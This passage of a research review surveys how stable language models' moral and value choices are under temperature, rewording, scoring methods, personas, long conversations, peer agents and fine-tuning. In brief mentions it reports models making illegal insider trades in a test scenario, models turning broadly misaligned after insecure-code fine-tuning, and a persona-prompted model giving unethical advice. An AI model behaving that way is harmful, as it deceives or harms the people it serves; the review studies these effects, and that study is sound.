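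Liu and Chu also found that the displacement between prompts with the same meaning grew as the prompts passed through the network, and that changing the prompt template usually moved the models' scores more than changing the question did. Their models had at most four billion parameters and mostly answered questions with known answers, so the size of the effect may differ for larger models facing dilemmas.

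### What sampling temperature changes

Temperature is the easiest factor to vary, because the researcher changes a setting and leaves the prompt alone. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside three other factors in *GYROval*. They wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable options. Half set obedience against emancipative values such as autonomy and equality, and half set sacred values against secular ones. A model's score is the share of its choices on the emancipative or secular side. Twenty models answered in English at temperature zero, and eleven of them also answered in Russian and at the temperature their developer recommends.

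The researchers tested whether the models kept the same rank order when a factor changed. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order. Each theme and each role has its own scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would change places a little, and the highest attainable correlation for these two factors is below 1. The percentages in brackets give each result as a share of the highest attainable value.

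| What changed | Emancipative scale | Secular scale |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 (97%) | 0.99 (99%) |
| Language | 0.90 (90%) | 0.79 (79%) |
| Theme | 0.59 (86%) | 0.41 (95%) |
| Role | 0.65 (82%) | 0.35 (62%) |

Temperature barely mattered, and the model's role in the decision mattered most. Models chose the emancipative or secular option in 80% of cases when judging somebody else's behaviour, 67% when giving advice and 57% when acting as an agent. The effect of role varied widely between models. On the emancipative scale, the gap between a model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring roles was 0.07 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.46 for GigaChat 2 Max. Reruns could not have predicted these differences, because half of the twenty models repeated their choices in about 99.5% of runs or more.

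The role result needs careful interpretation because different roles came with different scenarios, so no single choice was tested under more than one role. A change of role may also be a good reason to choose differently. For example, someone can approve of a stranger's defiance and still hesitate to defy an employer on a client's behalf.

A more serious problem is that the options always appeared in the same order. Where Didenko and colleagues could identify the emancipative or secular option by its wording, it was the second option 91.5% of the time. A model that tended to pick the second option would have looked emancipative and secular at every temperature. An early trial found no substantial order effect, but the records don't give its size. The researchers also used only one wording, so their results don't support their claim that the scores are robust to changes in how the prompt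 is formulated.

Averaging across scenarios can hide how temperature affects individual choices. A model might favour the emancipative option by a margin of 0.5 in one scenario and disfavour it by the same margin in another. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the emancipative option in the first scenario and never in the second. At a temperature of 1, it picks that option in 62% of runs in the first and 38% in the second. Both choices have become much less predictable, but the average is 50% at both temperatures.

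The effects of temperature don't cancel out for rare behaviour. If a model has a margin of 5 against some action, it takes that action in 0.005% of runs at a temperature of 0.5, 0.7% at 1 and 3.4% at 1.5. This fits the results from Libert and colleagues' insider-trading scenario, where the rate of illegal trades by DeepSeek and Qwen models rose about tenfold or more with temperature. A finding that temperature does no harm to average value scores is therefore not good evidence that it's safe for rare, serious acts.

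Lowering the temperature can make a model look more sensitive to wording. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) measured how far a model's rate of endorsing an action swings across four framings, some of them negated. When the temperature fell from 0.7 to zero, the swing grew by an average of 13 percentage points in seven models. The figure comes from an older version of the analysis, and only its direction is reliable. The direction makes sense because a model that endorses an action in 60% of runs under one framing and 40% under another has a swing of 20 points at a temperature of 1. At zero, it always gives the more likely answer, so the swing becomes 100 points. Reruns at zero also agree perfectly, so sampling stability and perturbation stability can move in opposite directions while the model's underlying leanings stay the same.

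### Instability that comes from the scoring

Scoring methods sometimes record a flip when the model's answer has not changed. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models six tests of knowledge and reasoning, using twelve prompt templates for each test. They first scored the answers with the usual automatic methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the option letters, and then had another model judge whether each reply matched the right answer.

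For Gemma 2, a small Google model, accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model scored the replies, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Much of the apparent sensitivity had come from the scoring method. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge model, so it is unlikely that the judge was just too lenient.

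These tests have right answers, which help a judge see that two replies mean the same thing. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, found a similar problem in moral judgments. They asked eight models, in six languages, about short stories, most of which describe a possible wrong, and collected 1.1 million replies. Some questions were plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and some negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). They scored each reply twice, by its opening yes or no and by the meaning of the whole sentence.

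The two readings disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. People's answers are ambiguous in the same way, since someone who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". The full sentences after negative questions gave nearly the same pattern of judgments as sentences the models had written freely, with a typical correlation of 0.94. A researcher who recorded only the opening word would have mistaken many changes in how the models used "yes" and "no" for changes in moral judgment.

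Better scoring didn't remove every effect of wording. The models tended to answer "no" even to plain questions, so on average they judged an act wrong 22 percentage points more often when asked whether it was right than when asked whether it was wrong. Averaging over both wordings cancels this effect but doesn't make either answer more trustworthy.

The largest figure in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's table, the 55% of verdicts that changed when models received no instructions, is also uncertain because of how the replies were scored. The model that sorted the free replies agreed with two human raters on only 48% and 56% of a sample, while the raters agreed with each other on 68%. Some of the 55% must therefore be disagreement about what a reply meant. The figures for the other two procedures don't have this problem, because the models stated their verdicts themselves.

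### Steady averages made of unsteady choices

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, report that models' scores were very stable under paraphrase. Eight models rated 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, which gave each model four scores from 0 to 5. When the researchers paraphrased every statement, the 32 new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. The correlation was high partly because "enticing" was every model's highest score, which would probably be true with any reasonable wording. The average difference between old and new scores is more informative. It was only 0.15 points, compared with standard deviations of 0.73 to 1.15 in people's scores.

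The same models were less consistent on a separate set of 42 questions about human nature, morality and reality, where they selected positions from a list. On average, two runs of one model gave different selections for 13% of the questions, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. Claude Opus 5's selections differed between runs on 5% of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's on 21%. The options were shuffled before each run, so these figures include the effects of option order as well as sampling.

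Averages are steadier than the choices behind them for two reasons. One is that averaging reduces error, as it does in surveys of people. If paraphrasing moved each of six ratings independently, by 0.37 points on average, their mean would typically move by only 0.15. The other is that flips in opposite directions cancel. Let $a$ be the share of choices that move from option A to option B after a perturbation, and $b$ the share that move from B to A. Then

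$$\text{flip rate}=a+b,\qquad \text{change in the share choosing B}=a-b$$

If 10% of a model's choices flip in one direction and 10% flip in the other, a fifth of its choices have changed but its overall score has not. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that surface edits flipped verdicts about equally in both directions. When they changed the procedure, 1,715 verdicts flipped to clear the narrator of blame and only 395 flipped to blame the narrator, so an average over dilemmas would have detected the effect.

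In Hua and colleagues' data, Gemma 2's accuracy on the science questions hardly varied across templates, yet on 14% of a sample of 50 questions it was right under some templates and wrong under others. On a harder science test the share was 48%. A ranking of models can hide even more change than an average, because it stays the same when all the models' scores rise or fall together. Didenko and colleagues therefore claim that the order of models is stable but reject the idea that the scores are.

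A steady average is evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that a model's character changes at random with each prompt, since such a model would have difficulty producing the same profile twice. But it doesn't show that the model holds any particular choice firmly. Someone who asks a model about a quarrel with a friend gets only one answer, so its errors aren't averaged out.

### Whether reasoning makes choices steadier

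The effect of having models reason before answering depends on what the researchers changed. If small changes flipped choices because models answer too quickly, reasoning first should help with every kind of change.

Reasoning seems to help with negation. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, the largest swing across framings was 47 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4.1 when it answered directly and 20 points for the version that reasons. Reasoning helps much less with the placement and order of instructions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared two reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same systems. With reasoning, the share of cases in which a model gave the same verdict under all three fixed-format procedures rose from 67.8% to 69.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 58.6% to 61.3% for DeepSeek's models. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons, reached 78.4% against 58.9% for GPT-4.1,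 but the two differ in much more than reasoning.

There is little evidence on paraphrases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models on ten pairs of reworded scenarios. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in nine or ten of the pairs, with and without reasoning. Even ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true flip rate as high as 26%, so the test can't detect a moderate effect of reasoning in either direction. Reasoning may make answers less stable across repeated runs, as Tosato and colleagues found with personality questionnaires.

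Reasoning may correct misunderstandings without settling close calls. A negated question is easy to misread, and writing out its reasoning can help a model work out what the question asks. Moving the instructions to the system message gives the model nothing to work out. The reasoning texts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined fit this explanation. When one model stopped to check its conclusion on a dilemma, the other models usually did too, which suggests that the dilemma itself was hard. Where a model checked itself under all three procedures, its verdicts still agreed in only 38% of cases, compared with 76% where it never checked.

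## Whether stability survives a change of persona or a long conversation

A model that gives the same moral answer in every run may give a different one when a prompt tells it to answer as someone else, or after an hour of conversation. If repeatable answers come from firmly held values, the models whose answers are most consistent across runs should also change their answers least under these conditions. One study has measured both how consistently models answer across runs and how much a persona changes their answers.

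### Repeating an answer and keeping it in another role

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave models a moral psychology questionnaire with 30 questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each answered with a rating from 0 to 5. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision, in which fifteen models each took on 100 personas. Each model answered every question ten times per persona at a temperature of 0.1, giving 30,000 ratings per model.

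Let $\bar y_{pq}$ be the average of the ten ratings that a model gives to question $q$ as persona $p$, and let $u_{pq}$ be their standard deviation. Moral robustness, $R$, is the inverse of the average spread within a persona. Moral susceptibility, $S$, is the average spread between personas:

$$R=\frac{1}{\operatorname{mean}_{p,q}\,(u_{pq})},\qquad S=\operatorname{mean}_{q}\big(\operatorname{SD}_{p}(\bar y_{pq})\big)$$

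Here $S$ is susceptibility, which is higher when choices change more. Libert and colleagues use the same letter for their stability score, which runs in the opposite direction. $R$ is a form of sampling stability.

| Model | $R$ | Average spread between repeats, in rating points | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.011 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.81 |
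| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.078 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Personas moved DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by similar amounts, although DeepSeek V3's ratings varied much more within sets of ten. DeepSeek V3 varied about as much as a model that, in every set, gives nine identical ratings and one that is a point off, for a standard deviation of 0.32. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied about as much as a model that does this in 3% of sets and gives ten identical ratings in the rest.

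Across all fifteen models, the correlation between $S$ and the logarithm of $R$ is about −0.03. Costa and colleagues conclude that the two properties are largely independent, but fifteen models are too few to establish that. A true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5 could easily produce this result, and the uncertainty is even larger because the models come from only six families. The first version of the paper tested a partly different set of models and reported a correlation of 0.27 between rescaled versions of the two measures. The data do count against a strong link between how well a model repeats itself and how far a persona moves it.

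As with assigned values, a shift under a persona may show only that the model follows instructions. On average, models rated purity at 4.40 under one persona and 1.02 under another. A model that gave the same rating under both would have played them badly, whatever its own values.

Ratings of care and fairness moved less, with an average $S$ of 0.63 for care and 0.55 for fairness, compared with about 0.91 for loyalty, authority and purity. Models might hold care and fairness more firmly, or most personas might share those values. The scale also left little room for a persona to raise these ratings, because without one the models already rated care at 4.1 and fairness at 4.4 on average.

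Refusals complicate the comparison between models. If a model playing a persona left even one question without a valid rating, the researchers dropped that persona from the model's results. A model that refused to play extreme characters could therefore seem less susceptible than one that played them.

### How a low temperature stretches the scale

The thirty-fold range of $R$ looks enormous beside the range of $S$, but it owes much to the temperature. Suppose two neighbouring ratings compete on one question and the model prefers one by a margin $m$. At temperature $T$, the standard deviation of its ratings follows from the two probabilities, and its inverse is

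$$R = e^{m/2T}+e^{-m/2T}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the spread shrinks to nothing and $R$ grows without limit.

| Margin $m$ | $R$ at $T=1$ | $R$ at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 148 |

Three models with these margins would look almost equally robust at a temperature of 1, but at 0.1 their robustness would span a wider range than that of all fifteen models in the study, although even the largest margin is modest. Real models have many different margins across 3,000 combinations of persona and question. If some of those margins are close to zero, $R$ grows more slowly as the temperature falls, roughly in proportion to $1/T$, but still without limit. $S$ stays finite because each average rating approaches the most likely rating, and the spread between personas levels off.

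At a temperature of 0.1, $R$ mostly reflects how many near-ties a model has. Rerunning a model is a poor way to tell large margins apart at any temperature, and at 0.1 even a margin of 2 produces almost no spread.

### Where robustness and susceptibility come from

Costa and colleagues also suggest why the two measures behave so differently. A model's family accounts for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of $R$, while its size has no systematic effect. They infer that $R$ depends mainly on post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, since each company does this differently. $S$ varies little and shows no clear family pattern, so they attribute it to pre-training, in which all the models learn from broadly similar text.

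The family pattern in $R$ is real. Sorting fifteen models into six groups at random would account for only about 36% of the variation on average. But models in one family often share training text and architecture as well as post-training, and they usually run on the same company's servers, which may add more or less randomness than another company's. At a temperature of 0.1, small differences of that kind could matter. An experiment that changed only the post-training would give better evidence of its effect. Costa and colleagues also conjecture, though nobody has tested it, that Claude models are robust because Anthropic trains them to criticise their own answers against written principles, which might give them a clearer idea of how each persona thinks.

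The case that pre-training determines $S$ is weaker. Model family accounts for about 54% of the variation in $S$, compared with the 36% expected by chance, but that difference isn't convincing with so few models. The narrow range could also arise simply because the descriptions make plain how each persona would answer. Any competent model would then give similar ratings, and $S$ would depend mostly on which personas the researchers chose.

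Further training can change $S$. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models to write insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated subjects too. $S$ rose by 37% to 112%, whereas the highest $S$ among the original fifteen models is 57% above the lowest. Robustness fell steeply, but much of that fall also occurred after harmless fine-tuning. Pre-training may still set the usual level of $S$, and ordinary post-training may change it little. In another experiment with two Qwen models, one of which was among those four, fine-tuning on good medical advice lowered $S$ by 2% in one and 13% in the other.

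A weakness of $S$ is that it also rises when a model gives more extreme ratings, even if the model puts the personas in the same order as before. After the insecure-code training, GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 in 73% of its answers as the personas, up from 19%, so part of its apparent susceptibility comes from using the ends of the scale more often.

### Characters that grow more alike

*Stick to your Role!* (2024) was the earliest large study of value stability across conversations. It tested 21 models that are now old. Each model chatted about an unrelated topic, such as chess or grammar, with a copy of itself that played a human user. It then answered a questionnaire on ten personal values. In some tests the model played a Tolkien character or a real person, and in others it had no role.

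The researchers borrowed two measures from psychology. Rank-order stability compares characters, and is high if the characters who value tradition most after a chat about chess also value it most after a chat about grammar. Ipsative stability compares values within one character, and is high if Gandalf puts benevolence above power after both chats. Both are correlations, with 1 meaning an identical order and 0 meaning no relation.

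No model kept the differences between its characters as stable as the differences between people. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, did best with Tolkien's characters, with a rank-order stability of 0.43, compared with 0.57 for people between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. The comparison favours the models, since the people had years to change and the models only moved to a different conversation.

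Mixtral's rank-order stability fell as conversations grew longer, from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, but its ipsative stability stayed high. These results would both follow if the characters it played were becoming more alike. When all the characters rank benevolence above power in the same way, each profile still holds from one chat to the next, but the differences between characters become so small that chance determines their order. A further analysis in the paper confirmed that the profiles were becoming more similar, which a researcher who measured only ipsative stability would have missed.

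When given no role to play, every fine-tuned assistant had higher ipsative stability than its base model. That seems to contradict Moore and colleagues, who found base models mostly more consistent. The disagreement may come from how indecision affects the two measures. Constant indecision counts as consistency on Moore and colleagues' measure, but on a value questionnaire it makes the ten scores nearly equal, so their order is mostly chance and ipsative stability is low.

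### Two explanations of persona drift

Researchers often use the term persona drift for what happened to Mixtral's characters too, although they drifted from an assigned role rather than from the model's normal assistant character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews the usual explanation for the loss of an assigned role, which is that the instruction setting the role comes at the start of the conversation and has less influence on the next word with every message that follows, so drift accumulates. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also describes a different idea, that a model without a human partner settles into the character its training reinforced most.

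Dilution can't be the whole explanation when a model leaves its normal assistant character, because that character comes from training and needs no instruction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the activations of three open models with between 27 and 70 billion parameters. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it 240 questions under five descriptions of each role. They averaged the activations over the answers in which the model really played the role, and did the same for answers in its normal character. The axis is the difference

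$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation in the normal character and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over all the roles. The position of any later answer is how far its activations extend in the direction $v$. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant's end, while ghosts and bards lie near the other.

This axis is close to the main direction along which the roles differ from one another. For one of the three models, Google's Gemma 2, Lu and colleagues could repeat that part of the analysis on the base model, and they found nearly identical directions. This gives limited support to Costa and colleagues' suggestion that models learn the differences between characters in pre-training. The support is limited because the base model was reading answers that the assistant version had written. The result shows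 that the base model represents these differences, but it gives little evidence of how far a persona would move its ratings.

### Which messages cause drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to fifteen turns. The assistants stayed close to their normal character when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. The most distant answers followed messages in which the user pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, confided distress, or asked for a particular literary voice. Answers close to the normal character followed requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits.

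Lu and colleagues then tested how well the latest user message predicts the model's position in its next answer. The message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The model's position therefore seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written. If each message instead pushed the model from wherever it already was, the message should have predicted the movement better than the position.

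One of their case studies fits this reading. A prompt gave Qwen 3 the persona of a broker of insider information, and it began to give unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the normal range. It then refused to answer a question about fake passports in half the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the analysis, since the latest message depends on the conversation before it. A user who has spent ten turns discussing whether a model is conscious will write a different eleventh message from one who has been fixing a spreadsheet, so history may matter a great deal by shaping what the user writes. To test whether it also changes the model's response to a given message, a researcher has to hold the message fixed and vary only what precedes it.

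If a researcher measures drift by comparing a model's first answer with its fifteenth, the difference combines the effect of the long history with the effect of a different question. The researcher can separate the two by repeating the first question at several later points, each time in a copy of the conversation that is then discarded.

### The same question after a long coding session

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used this method with real programming sessions that volunteers had donated. They copied a session at several points, told the model to set the work aside, and asked a short question, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. A judge model rated from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to the usual assistant manner. For example, a model might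 say it has no preferences after the filler but name Python after the session.

In 17 of 23 models, the difference between the two ratings was at least 0.30 points. Across 57 sessions, the shift in the main test model was present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly, whereas a shift that accumulated should have grown. In most tests the model saw only about 30,000 characters of the session, which could have hidden a slow build-up, but the pattern was the same when Ding and colleagues included the whole history. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect. Apparently, any real technical work changes a model's answers, regardless of the work's content or length.

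The size of the shift is uncertain. Five judge models scored the answers from the larger set of sessions and disagreed even on the shift's average direction, although they agreed on which models shifted more. The shift also varies widely among recent models, with 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

Answering "Python" instead of declining is a small change, and the questions concerned the model's manner rather than its moral choices. The result still matters for tests of values, because a model's baseline choice there can also be to decline. A model that declines to rank two patients in a fresh chat might choose between them after a long coding session, and a researcher could mistake its greater readiness to state a preference for a change of values. A short reminder that the model is an AI without aesthetic preferences restored the usual manner in nearly all the models.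 This shows the shift is reversible, but the reminder practically gave the model the expected answer.

### Movement over ten turns

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tracked values more directly. In each of its ten scenarios, a user faces a decision that sets two values against each other. Some set self-direction against security, such as whether to leave a stable job for freer but riskier work. Others set universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, against power. A second model played the user for ten turns. In some conditions the user favoured one value, and in some the researchers also steered the assistant towards one, either with written instructions or by adding a steering vector to its activations.

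They trained a simple classifier to estimate from the assistant's activations how strongly each value was present in an answer. The score $A_t$ at turn $t$ is the estimate for one value minus the estimate for its rival. Three measures summarise a conversation of $T$ turns:

$$\text{average effect}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t,\qquad \text{net drift}=A_T-A_1,\qquad \text{total variation}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|A_t-A_{t-1}|$$

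Scores of 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1 have a net drift of 0 and a total variation of 1. Scores that fall steadily from 1 to 0 over five turns have a net drift of −1 but a total variation of 0.25. A researcher who reported only one measure would miss either the swings in the first case or the steady decline in the second.

Without pressure from the user or the researchers, all three assistants leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the user and the researchers pushed in opposite directions, the average stayed on the side of this leaning in 39 of 48 comparisons. Liscio and colleagues conclude that a model's own bias determines which side prevails. The leaning need not be very firm to have this effect, since opposing pushes may roughly cancel and leave the average near where it started. When only the user pushed, pressure towards power moved the average to the power side, but pressure towards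 security did not reverse the stronger leaning towards self-direction. The security result is better evidence of firmness.

Early success often did not last. Qwen3-14B was instructed to favour self-direction while talking to a user who favoured security. Its score began at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 on the second turn, and stayed in that range. The opening message was the same in every condition, so the score fell as soon as the user began to push. This looks more like the quick response to the latest message that Lu and colleagues found than a gradual decline.

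Without steering, Qwen's total variation in the scenarios about self-direction and security was 0.89 per step, or about 8 points over nine steps. The average net drift was only −0.87, so most of the movement seems to have been back and forth. Some of it may be noise. If a score varies randomly around a fixed average with standard deviation $\sigma$, its total variation will be about $1.13\,\sigma$ per step even without drift. A researcher could estimate this noise floor by generating each answer several times from the same history.

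Very low variation can be just as misleading. In four conditions, a steering vector reduced the total variation of Llama 3.1 8B to between 0.13 and 0.20, compared with 0.39 to 0.77 under the other methods. The scores hardly changed because the assistant kept repeating the same phrases, just as a program that always replies "intervene" has a flip rate of zero. A judge model rated the text's coherence below 30 out of 100, but a researcher who looked only at the variation might take these for the most stable conversations in the experiment.

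The classifier's weaknesses limit all of these results. It was trained on short separate texts, nobody checked its scores for conversations against human judgment, and it estimates power particularly poorly. Its scores may also reflect the topic rather than the assistant's values. When a user starts to worry about the rent, a helpful answer will discuss money and risk, so the score may move towards security even if the assistant gives security no more weight.

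### How far other agents move a model

Models increasingly work in groups, where each reads what the others have written. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how much this changes the values that a model expresses. A model answered ten yes-or-no questions about a value after reading answers from five other agents, some of which had prompts that made them strongly endorse or reject it. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 10. If $\bar x$ is the average score of the other agents and $y$ is the model's own score, the researchers fitted the line

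$$y=\beta\bar x+c$$

The slope $\beta$ is the model's susceptibility to its peers. It is 0 if they have no effect on the model and 1 if the model moves point for point with their average.

| Model | Average $\beta$ over 56 values |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.605 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.562 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.452 |
| GPT-4o | 0.408 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.325 |

If the other agents' average fell from 8 to 4, Gemma's score would fall by about 2.4 points and Llama's by 1.3. These figures are averages across values, which differed widely. In Qwen3-8B, friendship and self-discipline hardly moved, while preserving one's public image moved a great deal. Liu and colleagues followed three values with slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28 through several layers of agents, in which each layer read the one before. If every layer passed on a share of a disturbance equal to the slope $\beta$, 94% of it would remain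 after three layers for the first value, 21% for the second and 2% for the third. In the experiment, too, the disturbance persisted where the slope was high and soon died out where it was low.

The slope generally rose when the prompt told Qwen3-8B to be open to others' views. It also rose when the other agents' answers were more varied but had about the same average score. Because the slope depends on these conditions, Liu and colleagues present $\beta$ as a way to compare models under one fixed procedure, not as a constant of each model. The effect of variety also makes it harder to call all of this influence a weakness. Five agents who reach one conclusion by different routes offer more reasons than five who repeat each other, and a person would be right to take them more seriously. To separate responding to reasons from merely conforming, researchers could compare the influence of agents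 that give arguments with that of agents that state only their conclusions.

It would help to know whether the models most affected by personas are also the most affected by peers. We can't tell from the results of Costa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, because GPT-4o is the only model that both groups tested.

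## Whether stable choices resist fine-tuning

A persona or a persuasive peer changes a model's answers only while it is in the conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can alter every later answer, and companies routinely fine-tune models for new tasks. If stable choices are firmly held, a model whose choices stay the same under small changes to the prompt should also keep more of them after fine-tuning.

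A researcher can measure how far a given amount of training moves a model's choices, or test whether the stability of those choices before training predicts how far they move. To test this, the researcher would measure how often rewording each dilemma changes the model's answer, fine-tune the model, and check whether training changed the answers that rewording had changed most often. Nobody appears to have published such a test for value-laden choices. The nearest evidence concerns facts, skills and groups of political opinions.

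### Whether a large margin protects an answer

Training shifts the scores of answers, as rewording does, so the margin calculation should apply to training too. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same reasoning to predict that a model will less often forget facts with large margins.

Experiments only partly support the idea that stable choices resist fine-tuning. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) trained models on random labels to make them forget a task. The models' earlier confidence in the correct answers only partly predicted how much they forgot. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) tracked the margins of individual facts during fine-tuning and estimated each training step's effect from the current slope. Five predictions of forgetting based on these estimates failed on new data, because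 estimates that are accurate for a single step can be inaccurate over a whole run.

A model's training history also seems to matter. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared text that was familiar to a model before it became an assistant with text that was unfamiliar. The assistant predicted both equally well, but after further training it forgot the unfamiliar text about four times as much. If values behave the same way, two choices with equal margins could differ greatly in how much training it takes to change them.

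One result seems to contradict the margin argument, though the probability scale alone could produce it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked models' preferences for particular animals during fine-tuning on neutral data. Preferences with higher initial probabilities fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. But if training raises an answer's log-odds by 0.5, a probability of 1% becomes 1.6%, while a probability of 20% becomes 29%, so the same shift looks fourteen times as large. A fairer comparison would use log-odds, as the margin does.

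### Opinions with different training histories

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test. They used American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans most often give different answers, and produced eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B by varying the share of Democratic answers in the training examples. Among responses that matched one side's answer, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99% across the versions.

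The researchers then retrained each version to find the mixture of examples that would bring it back to an even split. With supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic was enough, however one-sided the version had been. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two answers, balanced examples left the versions close to where they had started, and the most one-sided versions needed a clear majority of opposing examples. Strong leanings therefore resisted DPO to some extent but supervised fine-tuning very little, so any claim that a value resists training needs to specify the kind of training.

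Liu and colleagues also measured how often versions changed their answers under different kinds of pressure. The table shows average flip rates for four groups that had been through two rounds of training.

| Leaning after the first round, then the second | Override prompt | Steering vector | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, balanced | 58% | 30% | 27% |
| Balanced, Democratic | 39% | 30% | 29% |
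| Balanced, Republican | 10% | 16% | 36% |
| Republican, Republican | 2% | 6% | 20% |

Versions that leaned Republican throughout were the most stable under all three kinds of pressure, as the first view predicts. But the versions that moved from balanced to Republican changed more answers under further fine-tuning than the two groups above them, even though they resisted the prompt far better. Prompt tests alone would have suggested the opposite order for fine-tuning.

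The last two rows also suggest that training history matters, since both groups ended with a Republican leaning. But each group covers a range of leanings, and versions that received Republican examples twice may simply have larger margins. The figures are averages for groups of versions of one small model, so they can't show whether the same answers flipped under the prompt and under training.

### When training moves a model's values

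Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how far values move at each stage of turning a text predictor into an assistant. They asked models 550 questions on eleven topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and collected five free-form answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Averaging these probabilities over a topic's questions gives $v_s(t)$, the model's tendency towards stance $s$ at point $t$ in training. The drift magnitude between two points is

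$$M_s=v_s(t')-v_s(t)$$

Drift time is the fraction of training steps before the stance comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value. If support rises from 20% to 50% and comes within that margin of 50% after a tenth of the steps, the magnitude is 0.30 and the drift time is 0.1.

Supervised fine-tuning changed values early and sometimes by a large amount. Training a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely raised its share of neutral answers but raised its share of supportive ones by 15 points. The datasets differ in the same way. Bhatia and colleagues classified 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and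 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive, although both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

The next stage is usually preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it changes values little. Their abortion results support this, since no stance moved by more than 13 points under any of three methods. But on climate change, two of the methods raised support by 20 and 27 points, more than Alpaca had moved support on immigration. The low drift times for this stage are also weak evidence that stances change early, because a stance that barely moves is within the margin of error of its extreme almost from the start.

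Where values did not change, the training data may have contained little that would change them. The two answers in an ordinary preference pair mostly differ in style and take the same stance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore wrote pairs for 9,453 prompts in which one answer supported a value and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answer as better, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, still had no effect, but it penalizes departures from the starting model, and values changed more when the researchers weakened that penalty. A model may therefore keep its values through PPO because of a training setting, just as it can give repeatable answers because of a low temperature.

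### Why more training can make a behaviour easier to lose

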